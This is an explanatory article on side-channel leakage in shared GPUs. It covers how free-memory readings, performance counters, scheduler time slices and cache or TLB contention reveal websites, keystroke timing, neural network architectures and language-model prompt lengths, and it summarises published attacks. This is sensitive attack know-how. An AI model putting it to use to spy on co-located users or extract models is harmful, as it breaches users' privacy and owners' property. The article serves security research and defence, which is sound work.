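# Side-channel leakage from memory allocation sizes and performance counters in GPUs and AI accelerators

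## What can one program see of another on a shared GPU?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that carries out the same operation on many pieces of data at once. GPUs draw the screen on personal computers, and they train and run neural networks in data centres. Several programs often use one GPU, either at once or in turns. The hardware and system software keep the contents of each program's memory separate, but the programs share the same pool of memory, caches and arithmetic units. Software can also read totals for that use, including the amount of free memory, the number of memory transactions and the power the card draws. A program can learn something about the others from these totals. In *Rendered Insecure* (2018), Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues published what they believed to be the first general attacks of this kind between two programs on a GPU. They worked out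 which website a browser was displaying and how large a neural network's input layer was.

### How a GPU runs a program

A program that uses the GPU always starts on the CPU, the computer's main processor. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* describes how code on the CPU reserves memory on the GPU, copies data into it and launches a kernel, a function that the GPU runs in many threads at once, often millions. The driver, the software layer between programs and the GPU, passes on these requests. A neural network runs as a series of kernels. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for writing general-purpose GPU programs.

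The threads of a kernel form blocks, and each block runs on one of the GPU's tens or hundreds of streaming multiprocessors. Each multiprocessor has its own registers, arithmetic units and first-level (L1) cache, and runs threads in warps, groups of 32 that execute the same instruction together. All multiprocessors share a larger second-level (L2) cache, which sits between them and the device memory, where programs keep their data. L2 cache and memory have grown from 1.5 MB and 12 GB on the Tesla K40, which Naghibijouybari and colleagues give as a typical example, to 50 MB and 80 GB on the H100 of 2022, as listed in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024).

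Graphics programs use the same hardware through an interface such as OpenGL. They send shapes to the GPU, which starts a thread for every corner point, shape and pixel fragment. A web browser is a graphics program, so the content of a page affects how much memory the GPU uses and how much work it does to display the page.

Two programs on one GPU allocate device memory from the same pool and compete for the L2 cache and memory bandwidth. If the scheduler puts their thread blocks on the same multiprocessor, they also compete for its L1 cache and arithmetic units.

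### How programs come to share one

On a desktop computer, every application that draws through the GPU shares it with the others. Naghibijouybari and colleagues tested how closely programs share it. Their test programs recorded when each pixel was computed and on which multiprocessor, and encoded both in the pixel's colour, the only output such a program has. Two graphics programs ran at the same time, even when one filled a 1920×1080 screen, and they could share a multiprocessor. A CUDA program and a graphics program did not overlap. A long CUDA kernel froze the picture until it ended, whereas short kernels alternated with the drawing, with as little as one frame between kernels. This alternation is enough for one program to observe the other, since the observing program can take a reading after every frame.

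On servers, separate CUDA programs take turns by default. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture* chapter on its Multi-Process Service, kernels from different programs cannot run at the same time, and a scheduler gives each program a slice of time on the whole GPU. Kubernetes, which distributes programs in containers across a data centre's machines, also supports this mode. Administrators can choose short, medium or long slices, according to its *time slicing* page.

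Under the Multi-Process Service (MPS), programs no longer take turns on the GPU. NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service* presents this background service as a way for cooperating programs to share the GPU, and Kubernetes' *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service* also recommends it for cooperating workloads. Kernels from different programs may run at the same time and, as NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* explains, even on the same multiprocessor. An administrator can limit the share of threads available to each program, but this limit alone does not reserve hardware for any of them.

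The attack on a neural network in *Rendered Insecure* assumes MPS. An MPS server normally accepts only programs that run under one user account. An administrator can lift this rule, though NVIDIA warns them to check first that they can safely disregard isolation between users. A stranger's program could therefore share MPS with its target only if somebody has lifted the rule or runs both programs under the same account. Sources disagree about how well MPS separates memory. Wang and Oswald write that it lacks the address-space isolation of true virtualisation, while NVIDIA states in its current documentation that every program has a fully isolated address space. Even as NVIDIA describes it, the isolation protects the contents of memory but does not divide the caches or the bandwidth.

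NVIDIA's *Introduction* to Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) describes how the feature divides one GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own multiprocessors, L2 cache banks, memory controllers and paths between them. MIG is available on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs from the Ampere generation onwards, and Google Cloud's *Running multi-instance GPUs* lists models from the A100 to the GB200 that its customers can partition this way.

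Virtual machines can each receive what looks like a GPU of their own. According to NVIDIA's *Overview* of its virtual GPU software, the machines either take turns on the whole device or occupy separate MIG instances, and on two recent models several machines can take turns within one instance. Each virtual GPU has a fixed block of memory, which stays reserved until an administrator removes the virtual GPU. A neighbour's allocations come out of its own block, so they don't change how much memory is free in another machine's block.

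### Side channels and covert channels

A side channel is a measurable effect of a computation, other than its output, from which an observer can infer something secret. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, stress that these attacks do not rely on software faults, because the attacker observes hardware that is working as intended. The program that takes the measurements is called the spy, and the program it learns about is the victim. Some older GPU attacks do not use side channels but read data that a finished program left in memory. Clearing the memory before the next program receives it stops those attacks but has no effect on side channels.

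Much of the leakage on GPUs comes from contention, the slowdown or change in performance counter readings that one program causes in another when both use the same hardware. For example, the spy may load data into the L2 cache, and the victim may then load data that evicts some of it. The spy's next access to the evicted data takes longer and counts as a cache miss.

In a covert channel, two programs cooperate to communicate through the same physical effects. One program, the trojan, has access to a secret but no permitted way to send it out, so it varies its use of the hardware in an agreed pattern that the other program reads. Naghibijouybari and colleagues built a covert channel using memory allocation. The trojan allocated a fixed amount of GPU memory to send a 1 and did nothing to send a 0, while the receiver watched the amount of free memory. This carried about 4,000 bits a second.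 *PAGE404* (2026) describes a more recent channel in which the sender and receiver run in different MIG instances and communicate through 256 hardware counters that the instances share.

Wang and Oswald class covert channels as a subtype of side-channel attack. A working covert channel proves that some signal crosses the boundary between two programs, but it is weaker evidence that one can spy on the other, because the sender makes the signal as strong and regular as it can and a victim has no reason to. An earlier covert channel on GPUs relied on fine timing differences. Naghibijouybari and colleagues judged these too noisy for spying on a program that does not cooperate, because too many threads are active at once, so they used totals instead.

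### What the readings return

All these readings are coarse-grained, meaning each is a total or an average over many operations rather than a record of one instruction or memory access. Software can collect them without a hardware probe, so the attacker does not need to be near the machine.

Most simply, a program can ask the driver how much of the GPU's memory is free. In the machine-learning library PyTorch, *torch.cuda.memory.mem_get_info* returns the device's free and total memory. OpenGL and AMD's GPUs have equivalents. Naghibijouybari and colleagues could repeat the query every 60 microseconds, about 16,000 times a second. If two successive answers are 9,000 MB and 8,936 MB, some program has allocated 64 MB between the two readings. A series of readings therefore shows the sizes and times of allocations, but not what the memory holds.

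Performance counters are hardware registers that count events, and manufacturers provide them so that developers can find out why a program is slow. On the NVIDIA GPUs of 2018 they covered, among other things:

- reads and writes of device memory
- hits and misses in the caches
- instructions issued and executed, and the reasons why instructions had to wait
- how busy each type of arithmetic unit was

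A program reads performance counters through CUPTI, NVIDIA's profiling interface. *NVBleed* (2025), a study of the NVLink connections between GPUs, describes a counter that returns the total number of bytes a GPU has received over all its NVLinks, but not the contents of those bytes.

Telemetry consists of measurements such as power, temperature, clock speed and the throughput of the bus that connects the GPU to the CPU. NVIDIA exposes them through its management library, NVML, and administrators use them to check that a machine is healthy and well used. A power query returns one figure for the whole card, so it rises when any program makes the card work harder.

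### Whose figures the attacker can read

The same type of measurement can be easy or hard to obtain, depending on whose activity it describes. Published attacks differ more in this respect than a comparison of their headline accuracies would show.

In some attacks the spy reads only its own performance counters. The GPUs in *Rendered Insecure* let a program read the counts for its own kernels and no others, so Naghibijouybari and colleagues had the spy launch hundreds of short kernels in a row, each with the same cache accesses and arithmetic, and record the counters after each one. The counts should hardly change from kernel to kernel if the spy has the GPU to itself. A victim's activity changes them through contention, and the spy uses the series of changes as its signal. The spy needs no special rights over the victim, but it must run on the same GPU, at the same time or in close alternation,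 and have permission to use the counters, which NVIDIA granted to ordinary users at the time. A web page could not have acted as the spy, because WebGL, the graphics interface that browsers offer to pages, appeared to give access to neither the counters nor free memory.

A device-wide reading, by contrast, sums the activity of all programs on the device, whichever program reads it. Free memory is the clearest example. The spy can query it without competing with the victim for resources, but the figure does not show which program caused a change. If three programs share the GPU and the spy sees an allocation, it must guess which of the other two made it. MPS makes programs harder to tell apart even for administrators because, according to NVIDIA, its monitoring tools attribute the activity of all programs under MPS to the MPS server.

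Other attacks assume that the attacker attaches a profiler to the victim's own run. A profiler is a developer's tool that records what each kernel of a program did. Even an aggregate profile, which gives the number of calls and the total, average, minimum and maximum time for each kernel but not the order of the calls, describes the victim's kernels directly. A spy reading its own counters gets only a distorted version of this information. To use a profiler, however, the attacker must be able to start the victim program or have rights over it. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), a paper on machines with several GPUs, divides earlier attacks in a similar way. In one group, the attacker launches the kernel and measures its running time, counters or power from the CPU's side. In the other, a spy runs beside the victim and measures contention.

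Attackers sometimes have profiler access. For example, a company might sell a protected model that customers run on their own machines, where a customer could profile it. A cloud tenant usually can't profile what a neighbouring tenant is computing. A high score obtained with a profiler therefore shows that the totals contain the secret, but separate evidence is needed to show that a neighbour on the GPU could obtain those totals.

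### How researchers score an attack

People can't identify a website by looking at a list of memory allocations, so most of these attacks use a classifier, a program that learns to assign labels from examples. The researchers run the victim program many times with known secrets and record the spy program's readings for each run. They usually condense each series of readings into a few dozen statistics, such as its average, slope and skew, and train the classifier on these statistics and the correct labels.

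Testing the classifier on the same runs it was trained on would overstate its accuracy. To avoid this, researchers commonly use ten-fold cross-validation. They split the runs into ten parts, train the classifier on nine, test it on the remaining one, and repeat until each part has been used once for testing.

Precision and recall describe the errors for each label. Precision is the share of runs assigned a label that belong to it, and recall is the share of runs belonging to the label that the classifier found. Suppose ten test runs show a certain news site, and the classifier assigns that site's label to twelve runs, nine of them correctly. Its precision is 9/12, or 75%, and its recall is 9/10, or 90%. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which is about 82% here. It is low if either precision or recall is low, so a classifier cannot score well by giving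 every run the same label. Papers generally report averages over all labels.

These figures mean little without the number of possible answers. With 200 websites and the same number of runs for each, random guessing is right 0.5% of the time, so 90% accuracy would be a strong result. With two possible answers, guessing is right 50% of the time.

Many of the tests also use a closed candidate set, so the right answer is always one of the options the classifier was trained on. Real users also visit pages that no attacker has recorded, so even a low rate of false alarms matters. For example, a classifier might recognise 90% of visits to one site and mistake 0.5% of all other visits for it. If one visit in a thousand goes to that site, 100,000 visits will produce 90 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, a precision of roughly 15%. Precision is higher in the tests because visits to the site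 make up a far larger share of the test set than of ordinary browsing.

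## Why do totals carry information when single accesses cannot be seen?

A spy that can follow a victim's individual memory accesses learns more than one that reads only totals. On CPUs, attackers often follow individual accesses with Prime+Probe. A cache is divided into sets that each hold a few pieces of data, and the address of a piece of data determines its set. The spy fills one set with its own data, lets the victim run, then times reading the data back to learn whether the victim evicted any of it. If a secret determines which address the victim reads, this reveals something about the secret. *WebGPU-SPY* (2024) also describes a coarser version, the cache occupancy channel, in which the spy fills the whole cache and times reading the data back. This shows how much the victim used the cache, but not which part.

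### Obstacles to watching single accesses

Naghibijouybari and colleagues decided against fine-grained attacks such as Prime+Probe for three reasons. First, thousands of threads share small caches, so a spy can hardly tell which access displaced its data. Second, even if a program takes one branch when a secret bit is 1 and the other when it is 0, a warp executes both branches when its threads need different ones, so the spy may see the same activity either way. Third, the spy and the victim may never run at the same time, as with a CUDA program and a graphics program.

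Crowding proved less of a barrier than it seemed in 2018. The spy in *Spy in the GPU-box* used Prime+Probe on the L2 cache of a different GPU in the same machine. It kept its timing records in its own GPU's memory so that writing them would not disturb the cache it was monitoring. According to Wang and Oswald, this attack recovered the number of neurons in a neural network. *Generic and Automated Drive-by GPU Cache Attacks from the Browser* (2024) reports attacks that recovered a full encryption key from a GPU-based service in six minutes and detected keystrokes with F-measures between 82% and 98% on NVIDIA GPUs. In *Invalidate+Compare*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024) introduced a GPU cache attack that needs no timer, so making clocks less precise would not stop it.

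Crowding still makes these attacks slow or laborious. In *SLAC*, Xu, Roy and colleagues (2026) attacked Apple's M1 chip, whose CPU and GPU share a cache of 4,096 sets. Their spy program ran on the CPU and worked out how many lines (128-byte blocks) the GPU's work had occupied in each set. To get these counts right for more than 99% of the sets, it had to average 4,000 runs of the same work, or 1,000 if it also used the GPU to fill the cache. Before the attack, the researchers had to reconstruct the undocumented rule that assigns addresses to sets, whereas reading the amount of free memory takes one call to a documented function.

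The argument about branches is correct, but it doesn't cover memory addresses. Threads in a warp can execute the same instruction and still read different addresses. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) explains that a load takes longer when the threads touch more distinct cache lines. Researchers used this effect before 2018 to recover encryption keys, since the key influences which table entries the threads read. Naghibijouybari and colleagues pointed out that the attacker had to start the encryption in those attacks. The slowdown arises among the victim's own threads, so a neighbouring program can't use it in the same way.

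Two attacks from 2026 work even though the spy and the victim never run at the same time. One of them, described in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026), uses the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small store of recent translations from a program's addresses to physical ones. The TLB's contents survive when the GPU switches from one virtual machine to another, so the spy can fill it, wait for the victim's turn to end and then check which of its own entries are gone. Jin and colleagues preferred the TLB to the data caches because a victim can overwrite a whole data cache in a turn of a few milliseconds. Even in the TLB, heavy graphics work touched nearly all 256 sets within one turn, so knowing only whether the victim had used a set was of little value. The spy instead measured how many of the set's eight entries the victim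 had displaced. With these counts, Jin and colleagues identified web pages with up to 91% accuracy.

*TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no shared cache or TLB. The paper found that NVIDIA's scheduler lets a program run for at most about 2.1 milliseconds before another program gets its turn. Taking turns prevents direct contention between the programs, but it also lets a spy measure how long the victim's turn lasts. The spy runs an empty loop that takes 2.5 milliseconds uninterrupted, so the victim's turn interrupts it once. If the loop takes 3.2 milliseconds from start to finish, the spy subtracts the 2.5 milliseconds and another 0.2 for measurement overhead, and infers that the victim's turn lasted about 0.5 milliseconds.

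### How a network's architecture determines its totals

Totals are useful to an attacker because a neural network repeats almost the same work every time it runs. The number, types and sizes of layers in its architecture determine which kernels the GPU runs, and the kernels determine how many bytes the GPU moves and how many operations it performs.

A fully connected layer is the simplest example. It takes n input numbers and produces m output numbers, each a weighted sum of all the inputs, so it has m × n weights. To compute the outputs, the GPU performs m × n multiplications and about as many additions. If every number takes two bytes, the GPU reads 2mn bytes of weights and 2n bytes of input, and writes 2m bytes of output. These totals depend on m and n but not on the values of the weights, so they are the same for trained and random weights. An attacker can therefore record examples of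 a known architecture without having the victim's weights.

Totals vary a little from run to run because other programs are active and the caches don't always start in the same state. The choice of software can make a larger difference. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) describes how TensorRT, a framework for running trained networks, times several implementations of an operation and picks the fastest. The same layer may therefore run as different kernels on two GPUs, and examples recorded on one may not match runs on the other.

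Kim and colleagues tested how much the victim's data affect the pattern. They recorded the time-slice measurements while the victim trained each of 20 image-recognition networks, and trained a classifier to tell the networks apart. The average F-measure was 94.80% when the victim used the same 4,000 images as in the recordings and 94.00% when it used different ones, which shows that the architecture shaped the pattern far more than the images did. The readings form a sequence in time, so the test doesn't show that totals alone would have been enough. Other programs on the GPU lowered the average F-measure much more than changing the images did, to 85.87% when the number of programs was fixed and to 50.16% in the worst case when it changed.

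### Working out the shape of a layer

Suppose an attacker sees a program allocate 32 MiB and knows that the memory holds the 16-bit weights of a single fully connected layer. The allocation is 2²⁵ bytes and each weight takes two, so the layer has 2²⁴ weights. The number of inputs times the number of outputs must equal 2²⁴, so both are powers of two. If the attacker also assumes that each lies between 1,024 and 16,384, only five shapes are possible.

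| Inputs × outputs | Output for one input | 128-byte lines written | Input and output together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 × 1,024 | 2 KiB | 16 | 34 KiB |
| 8,192 × 2,048 | 4 KiB | 32 | 20 KiB |
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 8 KiB | 64 | 16 KiB |
| 2,048 × 8,192 | 16 KiB | 128 | 20 KiB |
| 1,024 × 16,384 | 32 KiB | 256 | 34 KiB |

An 8 KiB output holds 4,096 two-byte numbers, so the layer has 4,096 outputs and must also have 4,096 inputs.

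Free memory would probably not reveal this second figure. CUDA manages GPU memory in pages of 2 MiB by default, as Jin and colleagues note. If free memory changes only in steps of that size, the weights take up exactly 16 steps, but an 8 KiB output is only 1/256 of a step. It either fits into a page the program already holds, leaving free memory unchanged, or takes up one new page. The same is true of the other four possible outputs, so all five shapes look alike. The attacker could tell them apart if the program processed 1,024 inputs at once and allocated memory for all the outputs together, because the five possible totals would then be 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 MiB, each a different number of steps.

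A traffic counter can distinguish the shapes even for one input. If it counts writes in lines of 128 bytes, the 8 KiB output adds 64 to the count, while the other shapes would add 16, 32, 128 or 256. A counter that combines reads and writes is less useful. An attacker would have to detect a difference of a few KiB in more than 32 MiB of traffic, and even a perfect reading could not distinguish a layer with 8,192 inputs and 2,048 outputs from one with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs. A further total helps only if it differs among the shapes still possible, so a count of multiplications would add nothing, because all five shapes need 2²⁴ of them.

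The example also assumes that the counter records the victim's traffic and little else. A spy that reads only its own counters would have to infer the victim's 64 writes from their effect on its own cache misses. Counting writes to the L2 cache is also more reliable here than counting writes to device memory, because a small output may stay in the cache until the next layer reads it.

### How much information a total can hold

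Information theory measures this kind of narrowing down in bits. Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit, and choosing among N takes log₂ N bits. Identifying one of the five layer shapes therefore takes about 2.3 bits, and identifying one of 90 equally likely networks takes about 6.5. On a GPU with 80 GiB of memory, a free-memory reading in 2 MiB steps can have 40,960 values, so it can carry at most 15.3 bits. In principle, one reading is more than enough to identify one network out of 90.

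How much a memory reading reveals depends on the candidate networks. If the 90 networks form 30 groups of three, and only networks in the same group use the same amount of memory, a perfect reading supplies log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. The remaining 1.6 bits needed to identify the network must come from another source, such as a traffic counter. The general measure is mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about the secret X before the attacker sees the reading Y, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty afterwards. Here H(X) is small because the attacker already has a list of 90 networks. Without the list, there would be far more possible architectures, and more of them would remain possible after the same reading.

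The data-processing inequality says that a summary can't contain more information about a secret than the data it is computed from. If X is the secret, Y is a full trace of the victim's activity, and Z is a summary computed from Y alone, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). An ideal observer with unlimited examples would therefore lose nothing by keeping the whole trace.

A real classifier, however, has to learn from a limited number of examples, and a summary can make this easier. Naghibijouybari and colleagues had ten recordings of each of 200 websites. They first compared whole series of memory allocations using dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two series in time to find the best match. This took a lot of computation, and they got better accuracy by condensing each series into 37 statistics and using ordinary classifiers. One likely reason is that a delay by the scheduler shifts everything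 that follows in a series but hardly changes its average or the number of allocations.

Averaging also reduces random errors. If N readings have independent errors with standard deviation σ, their average has an error with standard deviation σ/√N, so averaging 10,000 readings cuts the standard deviation by a factor of 100. A steady disturbance doesn't average out, but an attacker can sometimes subtract it. On the M1, tasks such as drawing the display displaced one to four of the spy's cache lines in a typical set. Xu and colleagues recorded a run without the victim's data accesses and subtracted it from the run that included them.

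They also tried adding up cache sets instead of averaging over runs. They combined the 4,096 sets into 64 groups of 64 and checked only whether the victim had used each group. With the spy on the CPU alone, a single run was enough. The spy missed 0.17% of the groups the victim had used and wrongly reported 2.63% of the unused groups as used. This works only if each item the victim reads covers a whole group, so that the group's total jumps from near 0 to near 64.

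The grouping made the readings more reliable but less detailed. When Xu and colleagues used it to follow the output of TinyLlama, a small language model, they divided the 3,000 most common tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes, into 128 groups, with more than 20 tokens per group on average. The spy's reading could only narrow the output down to a group, so they ran their own copy of the model and chose the token in that group with the highest predicted probability.

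### What totals leave out

Totals do not preserve order. Take a network that goes from 1,024 numbers to 4,096 and back to 1,024, and another that goes from 4,096 to 1,024 and back to 4,096. Both have two fully connected layers, each with 8 MiB of 16-bit weights. For one input, both networks perform about 8.4 million multiplications and write 10 KiB of outputs, so these totals cannot distinguish them. A spy could tell them apart by taking a reading after each layer, since the first layer writes 8 KiB in the first network and 2 KiB in the second.

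The values of the weights also cannot be learned from totals of bytes and operations, because the totals do not depend on those values. The weights of the 4,096 × 4,096 layer take up 2²⁸ bits, or about 268 million, compared with the 2.3 bits needed to find its shape. Someone who has learned only the architecture would still have to train the network to get a working copy.

Horvath and colleagues did recover weights from a GPU, using a much more detailed measurement. They placed an electromagnetic probe on NVIDIA's Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small computers for devices such as cameras and drones. A GPU can't compute a long weighted sum in one step, so it adds up partial results, each of which depends on only a few weights. The attack uses the electromagnetic signal, which depends slightly on the bits of each partial result.

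The attacker guesses a weight, calculates the partial results it would produce for many known inputs, and predicts the signal from the number of 1s in each result. For a simplified example with whole numbers, take the inputs 3 and 5. A weight of 2 would give 6 and 10, which are 110 and 1010 in binary. These each have two 1s, so the signal should be equally strong both times. A weight of 3 would give 9 and 15, which are 1001 and 1111, so the second signal should be stronger. Over many inputs, the predictions for the correct weight match the measurements best.

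The attack requires physical access to the device, knowledge of the network's architecture and an identical device to practise on. On the Jetson Nano, Horvath and colleagues spent ten days recording signals and another one to two days aligning them, partly because the GPU doesn't schedule its threads at fixed times. On the Orin Nano, recording and aligning took one day each. After that, each weight took five to six minutes. At six minutes each, the 2²⁴ weights of the example layer would take about 190 years one after another, although an attacker can work on many weights in parallel. If the attacker doesn't know the architecture, Horvath and colleagues suggest getting it from earlier side-channel attacks, so an attack based on totals could supply the architecture for an attack like theirs.

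The totals also reveal little about the content of the input. A dense network, one that uses all its weights for every input, does nearly the same work for any two inputs of equal length. If the 4,096 × 4,096 layer in a language model processes a 200-token prompt, it performs 200 × 2²⁴ multiplications and writes 200 × 8 KiB, whether the prompt is about cancer or football. A 400-token prompt doubles both figures. The totals, like the memory the model sets aside for each token, therefore reveal the length of the text but not its subject. Models that send different tokens through different parts of the network are an exception, because the amount of work in each part depends on the text.

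Even in a dense model, single memory accesses can reveal information that is missing from the totals. A language model first looks up each token in a table, and in TinyLlama each row takes up 4 KB. Every lookup therefore reads the same number of bytes, but the rows lie at different addresses and so fall into different cache sets. Xu and colleagues used this to work out which disease or stock ticker a prompt mentioned, with accuracies between 76% and 95% across two small models. The spy had to choose from a list of 1,000 common diseases or 100 tickers, and every prompt contained exactly one item from the list.

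## What do changes in free GPU memory reveal?

Free memory is the easiest GPU total to obtain, since a spy can read it with an ordinary application's permissions. Naghibijouybari and colleagues used this number alone to recognise web pages, follow a user from page to page within a site, and time keystrokes in a password box.

### From one number to a list of allocations

The difference between two successive readings of free memory gives the size of an allocation or release. A spy that takes a reading every 60 microseconds can time each change to within 60 microseconds. On a screen that redraws 60 times a second, each frame lasts 16.7 milliseconds, long enough for almost 280 readings.

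The method fails when two events occur between consecutive readings. Allocations of 1 MB and 3 MB then look like a single 4 MB allocation, and a block that a program allocates and immediately releases goes undetected. This mattered little for web pages, where the spy reliably detected all the allocations.

Changes in free GPU memory show the sizes of allocations less exactly than their times. The reported amount of free memory changed in steps of 128 KB, which was also the smallest allocation that Naghibijouybari and colleagues saw when a full-screen browser displayed a page. At four bytes per pixel, 128 KB holds a 256-by-128-pixel image.

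### Recognising web pages

Each web page produces its own series of allocations because of the way a browser displays it. In Chrome, one process works out what the page looks like and another passes the result to the GPU. In version 63, which the researchers used, the first process normally computed the pixels on the CPU. The second copied them into GPU memory as rectangular tiles, which the GPU combined with the browser's own buttons and bars. Users could also turn on GPU rasterization, which made the GPU compute the pixels itself from triangles and lines.

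Web pages differ in the number and size of their objects, so their allocations differ too. Google's front page produced roughly 50 allocations and Amazon's roughly 120. Each page's series of allocations stayed consistent across repeated loads, and caching did not affect it.

For the main experiment, Naghibijouybari and colleagues ran the spy in the background on a computer with an NVIDIA GeForce GTX 745. They loaded the front pages of the 200 most popular websites ten times each, in a full-screen window with GPU rasterization on. They computed 37 statistics from each series, including the number of allocations, the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and slope of the sizes, and two measures of the shape of the size distribution. They computed these separately for the first and second half of the series, and added the slope and average of shorter segments. The statistics therefore preserve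 some information about the order of the allocations, which a single total for the page would lose.

The best of three classifiers was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees. It reached an F-measure of 89.9%, with 90.4% precision and 90.0% recall. The two simpler methods reached F-measures of 83.1% and 84.6%.

With Chrome's default settings, precision fell to 59%, probably in part because the CPU then delivers the page as tiles of equal size, which hides some of the differences between objects. The researchers expected Chrome to make GPU rasterization the default soon, so the 59% figure may not apply to later versions.

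Jana and Shmatikov had already identified websites from a browser's use of main memory, which they tracked through procfs, a part of Linux that publishes figures about running programs. Naghibijouybari and colleagues report that this earlier attack identified 78% of visits to 100 sites. The GPU attack was more accurate with twice as many candidate sites, although the browser versions and test conditions differed.

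All the results come from one graphics card model and one version of Chrome. The study does not test how well old recordings match later versions of a page, and front pages change over time, on news sites several times a day.

### Windows of other sizes

A web page takes up less memory in a small window, and some pages also leave out or rearrange objects. In the 2018 study, a classifier trained on full-screen recordings still averaged 82% accuracy in a 1280×810-pixel window and 63% in an 800×600 window.

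*Side Channel Attacks on GPUs* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of the study, reports a much worse result for the attack. The researchers recorded pages at seven sizes, from 320×568, the size of a phone screen, to the full 1920×1080. A classifier trained on full-screen recordings of 100 sites had a precision below 10% at the other sizes. These included 800×600, where the earlier test had given 63% even with 200 sites, which should be harder to tell apart than 100. The journal version doesn't explain the difference. The researchers concluded from the lower figure that the original attack was not robust to a change of window size.

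The attack therefore has an added step in which the spy first works out the size of the window. A larger window leads to larger allocations, and the most useful statistics were the largest allocation, the variation in size and the skew, a measure of how lopsided the distribution is. The classifier recognised the seven window sizes with F-measures between 93% and 99%. The spy then uses a second classifier, trained on pages recorded at the detected size. The second-stage classifiers had a precision between 92% and 94% for 100 sites.

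The researchers trained and tested each page classifier on recordings of a single window size, so its precision doesn't account for mistakes in identifying the size. If the spy gets the size right 95% of the time and then the page right 93% of the time, it gets both right about 88% of the time. When it gets the size wrong, it uses a classifier trained for a different size, which had reduced precision to below 10%.

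The extra step also adds work to preparing the attack. An attacker who records ten loads of each of 100 pages in seven window sizes needs 7,000 recordings. Users can also drag a window to a size between those seven, which the published tests don't cover.

### Following a user within a site

Once the spy knows the site, it can try to identify the next page the user opens. Naghibijouybari and colleagues tested this on Facebook and Bank of America's site. On Facebook, the spy had to distinguish signing in from creating an account. On Bank of America's site, it also had to recognise which type of account a user was opening. The random forest achieved 94.8% precision. The researchers expected higher precision than for identifying websites because there were far fewer possible answers.

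The most detailed attack used Facebook's password box. Whenever the box changed, the CPU drew the new character and the browser sent an image of the whole box to the GPU, using 1,024 KB of GPU memory. The boxes for creating an account were larger and needed more memory, so an attacker could tell from the allocation size which form the user was filling in.

The times of the allocations revealed the keystrokes. An idle box was redrawn about every 600 milliseconds, presumably because of the blinking cursor, but a keystroke caused a redraw at once. Suppose a keystroke triggers a redraw, the next comes 600 milliseconds later, and another comes only 200 milliseconds after that. The last redraw is early, so it marks a second keystroke, 800 milliseconds after the first. In a recording of a six-character password, six intervals were clearly shorter than the rest, so the spy could count the characters.

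To check the timing, the researchers modified the browser to record the true time of 250 key presses. After they subtracted a constant delay of about 10 milliseconds from the spy's measurements, the remaining error averaged less than 0.1% of the interval, with a standard deviation of 3.1%, or about 6 milliseconds. More than 70% of the measurements were within 4 milliseconds of the true value.

Such intervals can help an attacker guess a password, because some pairs of keys take longer to type than others. Earlier research had used this effect, and Naghibijouybari and colleagues showed that their measurements were precise enough to do the same. For 25 pairs, the letter a followed by each letter from b to z, the measured intervals closely matched the true ones. However, each measured interval was an average of five measurements, and in a single sign-in a user types each pair only once. The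 study did not recover a password from the intervals.

### When the page is not on the list

The website tests all use a closed candidate set. A classifier with 200 labels and no "none of these" option must assign one of those labels to every unknown page. Each label receives 0.5% of the unknown pages on average, and a label whose page has a common layout may receive more.

False alarms matter most when the spy is looking for a rare page. Suppose the page makes up 0.1% of all loads, and the spy's detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate on other pages. In 100,000 loads, the detector raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, a precision of about 8%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09% for half the alarms to be correct.

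The same detector does much better on a popular page. If the target makes up 5% of loads, the detector raises 4,500 correct alarms and 950 false ones, so about 83% of its alarms are right. The attack is therefore better at identifying visits to the most popular sites than visits to rarely viewed pages, such as one about a particular illness. Waiting for a second alarm may not help much, because a page produces nearly the same series of allocations at every load. A page that resembles the target once will probably resemble it again.

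A spy is more likely to guess correctly if it has other information about the victim. For example, if it already knows that the user has opened a bank's website, only a few next pages are likely, so a test with a short list of candidates is more realistic.

### What a language model's cache could reveal

Language models also use more memory for some inputs than for others. A model produces text one token at a time, and for each new token it compares the current position with all earlier ones. To avoid recomputing the same numbers, it stores two lists of numbers, the key and the value, for every token in every layer. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text.

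The following figures are a calculation and not the result of an attack. Take a model with 32 layers, each of which stores keys and values for 8 heads, the parts of a layer that carry out the comparison. Each key and each value consists of 128 numbers of 16 bits, or two bytes. One token then adds

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB

to the cache. The first factor of 2 stands for the key and the value, and the last for the two bytes per number.

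With CUDA's usual steps of 2 MiB, a cache that grows by 128 KiB per token fills one step after 16 tokens.

A prompt of 200 tokens needs 25 MiB, so the program would take 13 steps of 2 MiB. Any prompt from 193 to 208 tokens would take the same number of steps, so the spy could narrow the length to those 16 values. If the model then wrote 50 tokens a second, free memory would fall by another 2 MiB every 0.32 seconds. The spy could use these changes to work out when the answer began, how fast the model was writing and roughly how long the answer was.

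The interval of 16 tokens applies only if all layers of the cache grow within one allocation. If each layer has its own allocation, a token adds 4 KiB to each, so a 2 MiB step lasts for 512 tokens. All 32 layers then need a new step at once, and the spy sees free memory fall by 64 MiB every 512 tokens. If keys and values also have separate allocations, free memory falls by 128 MiB every 1,024 tokens, and many short prompts would look exactly alike.

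When several conversations share one cache, the spy can measure the total but also can't tell which conversation is growing or how much each one adds. For example, if eight conversations each receive a new token in every round, the shared cache grows by 1 MiB per round and free memory falls by 2 MiB every second round.

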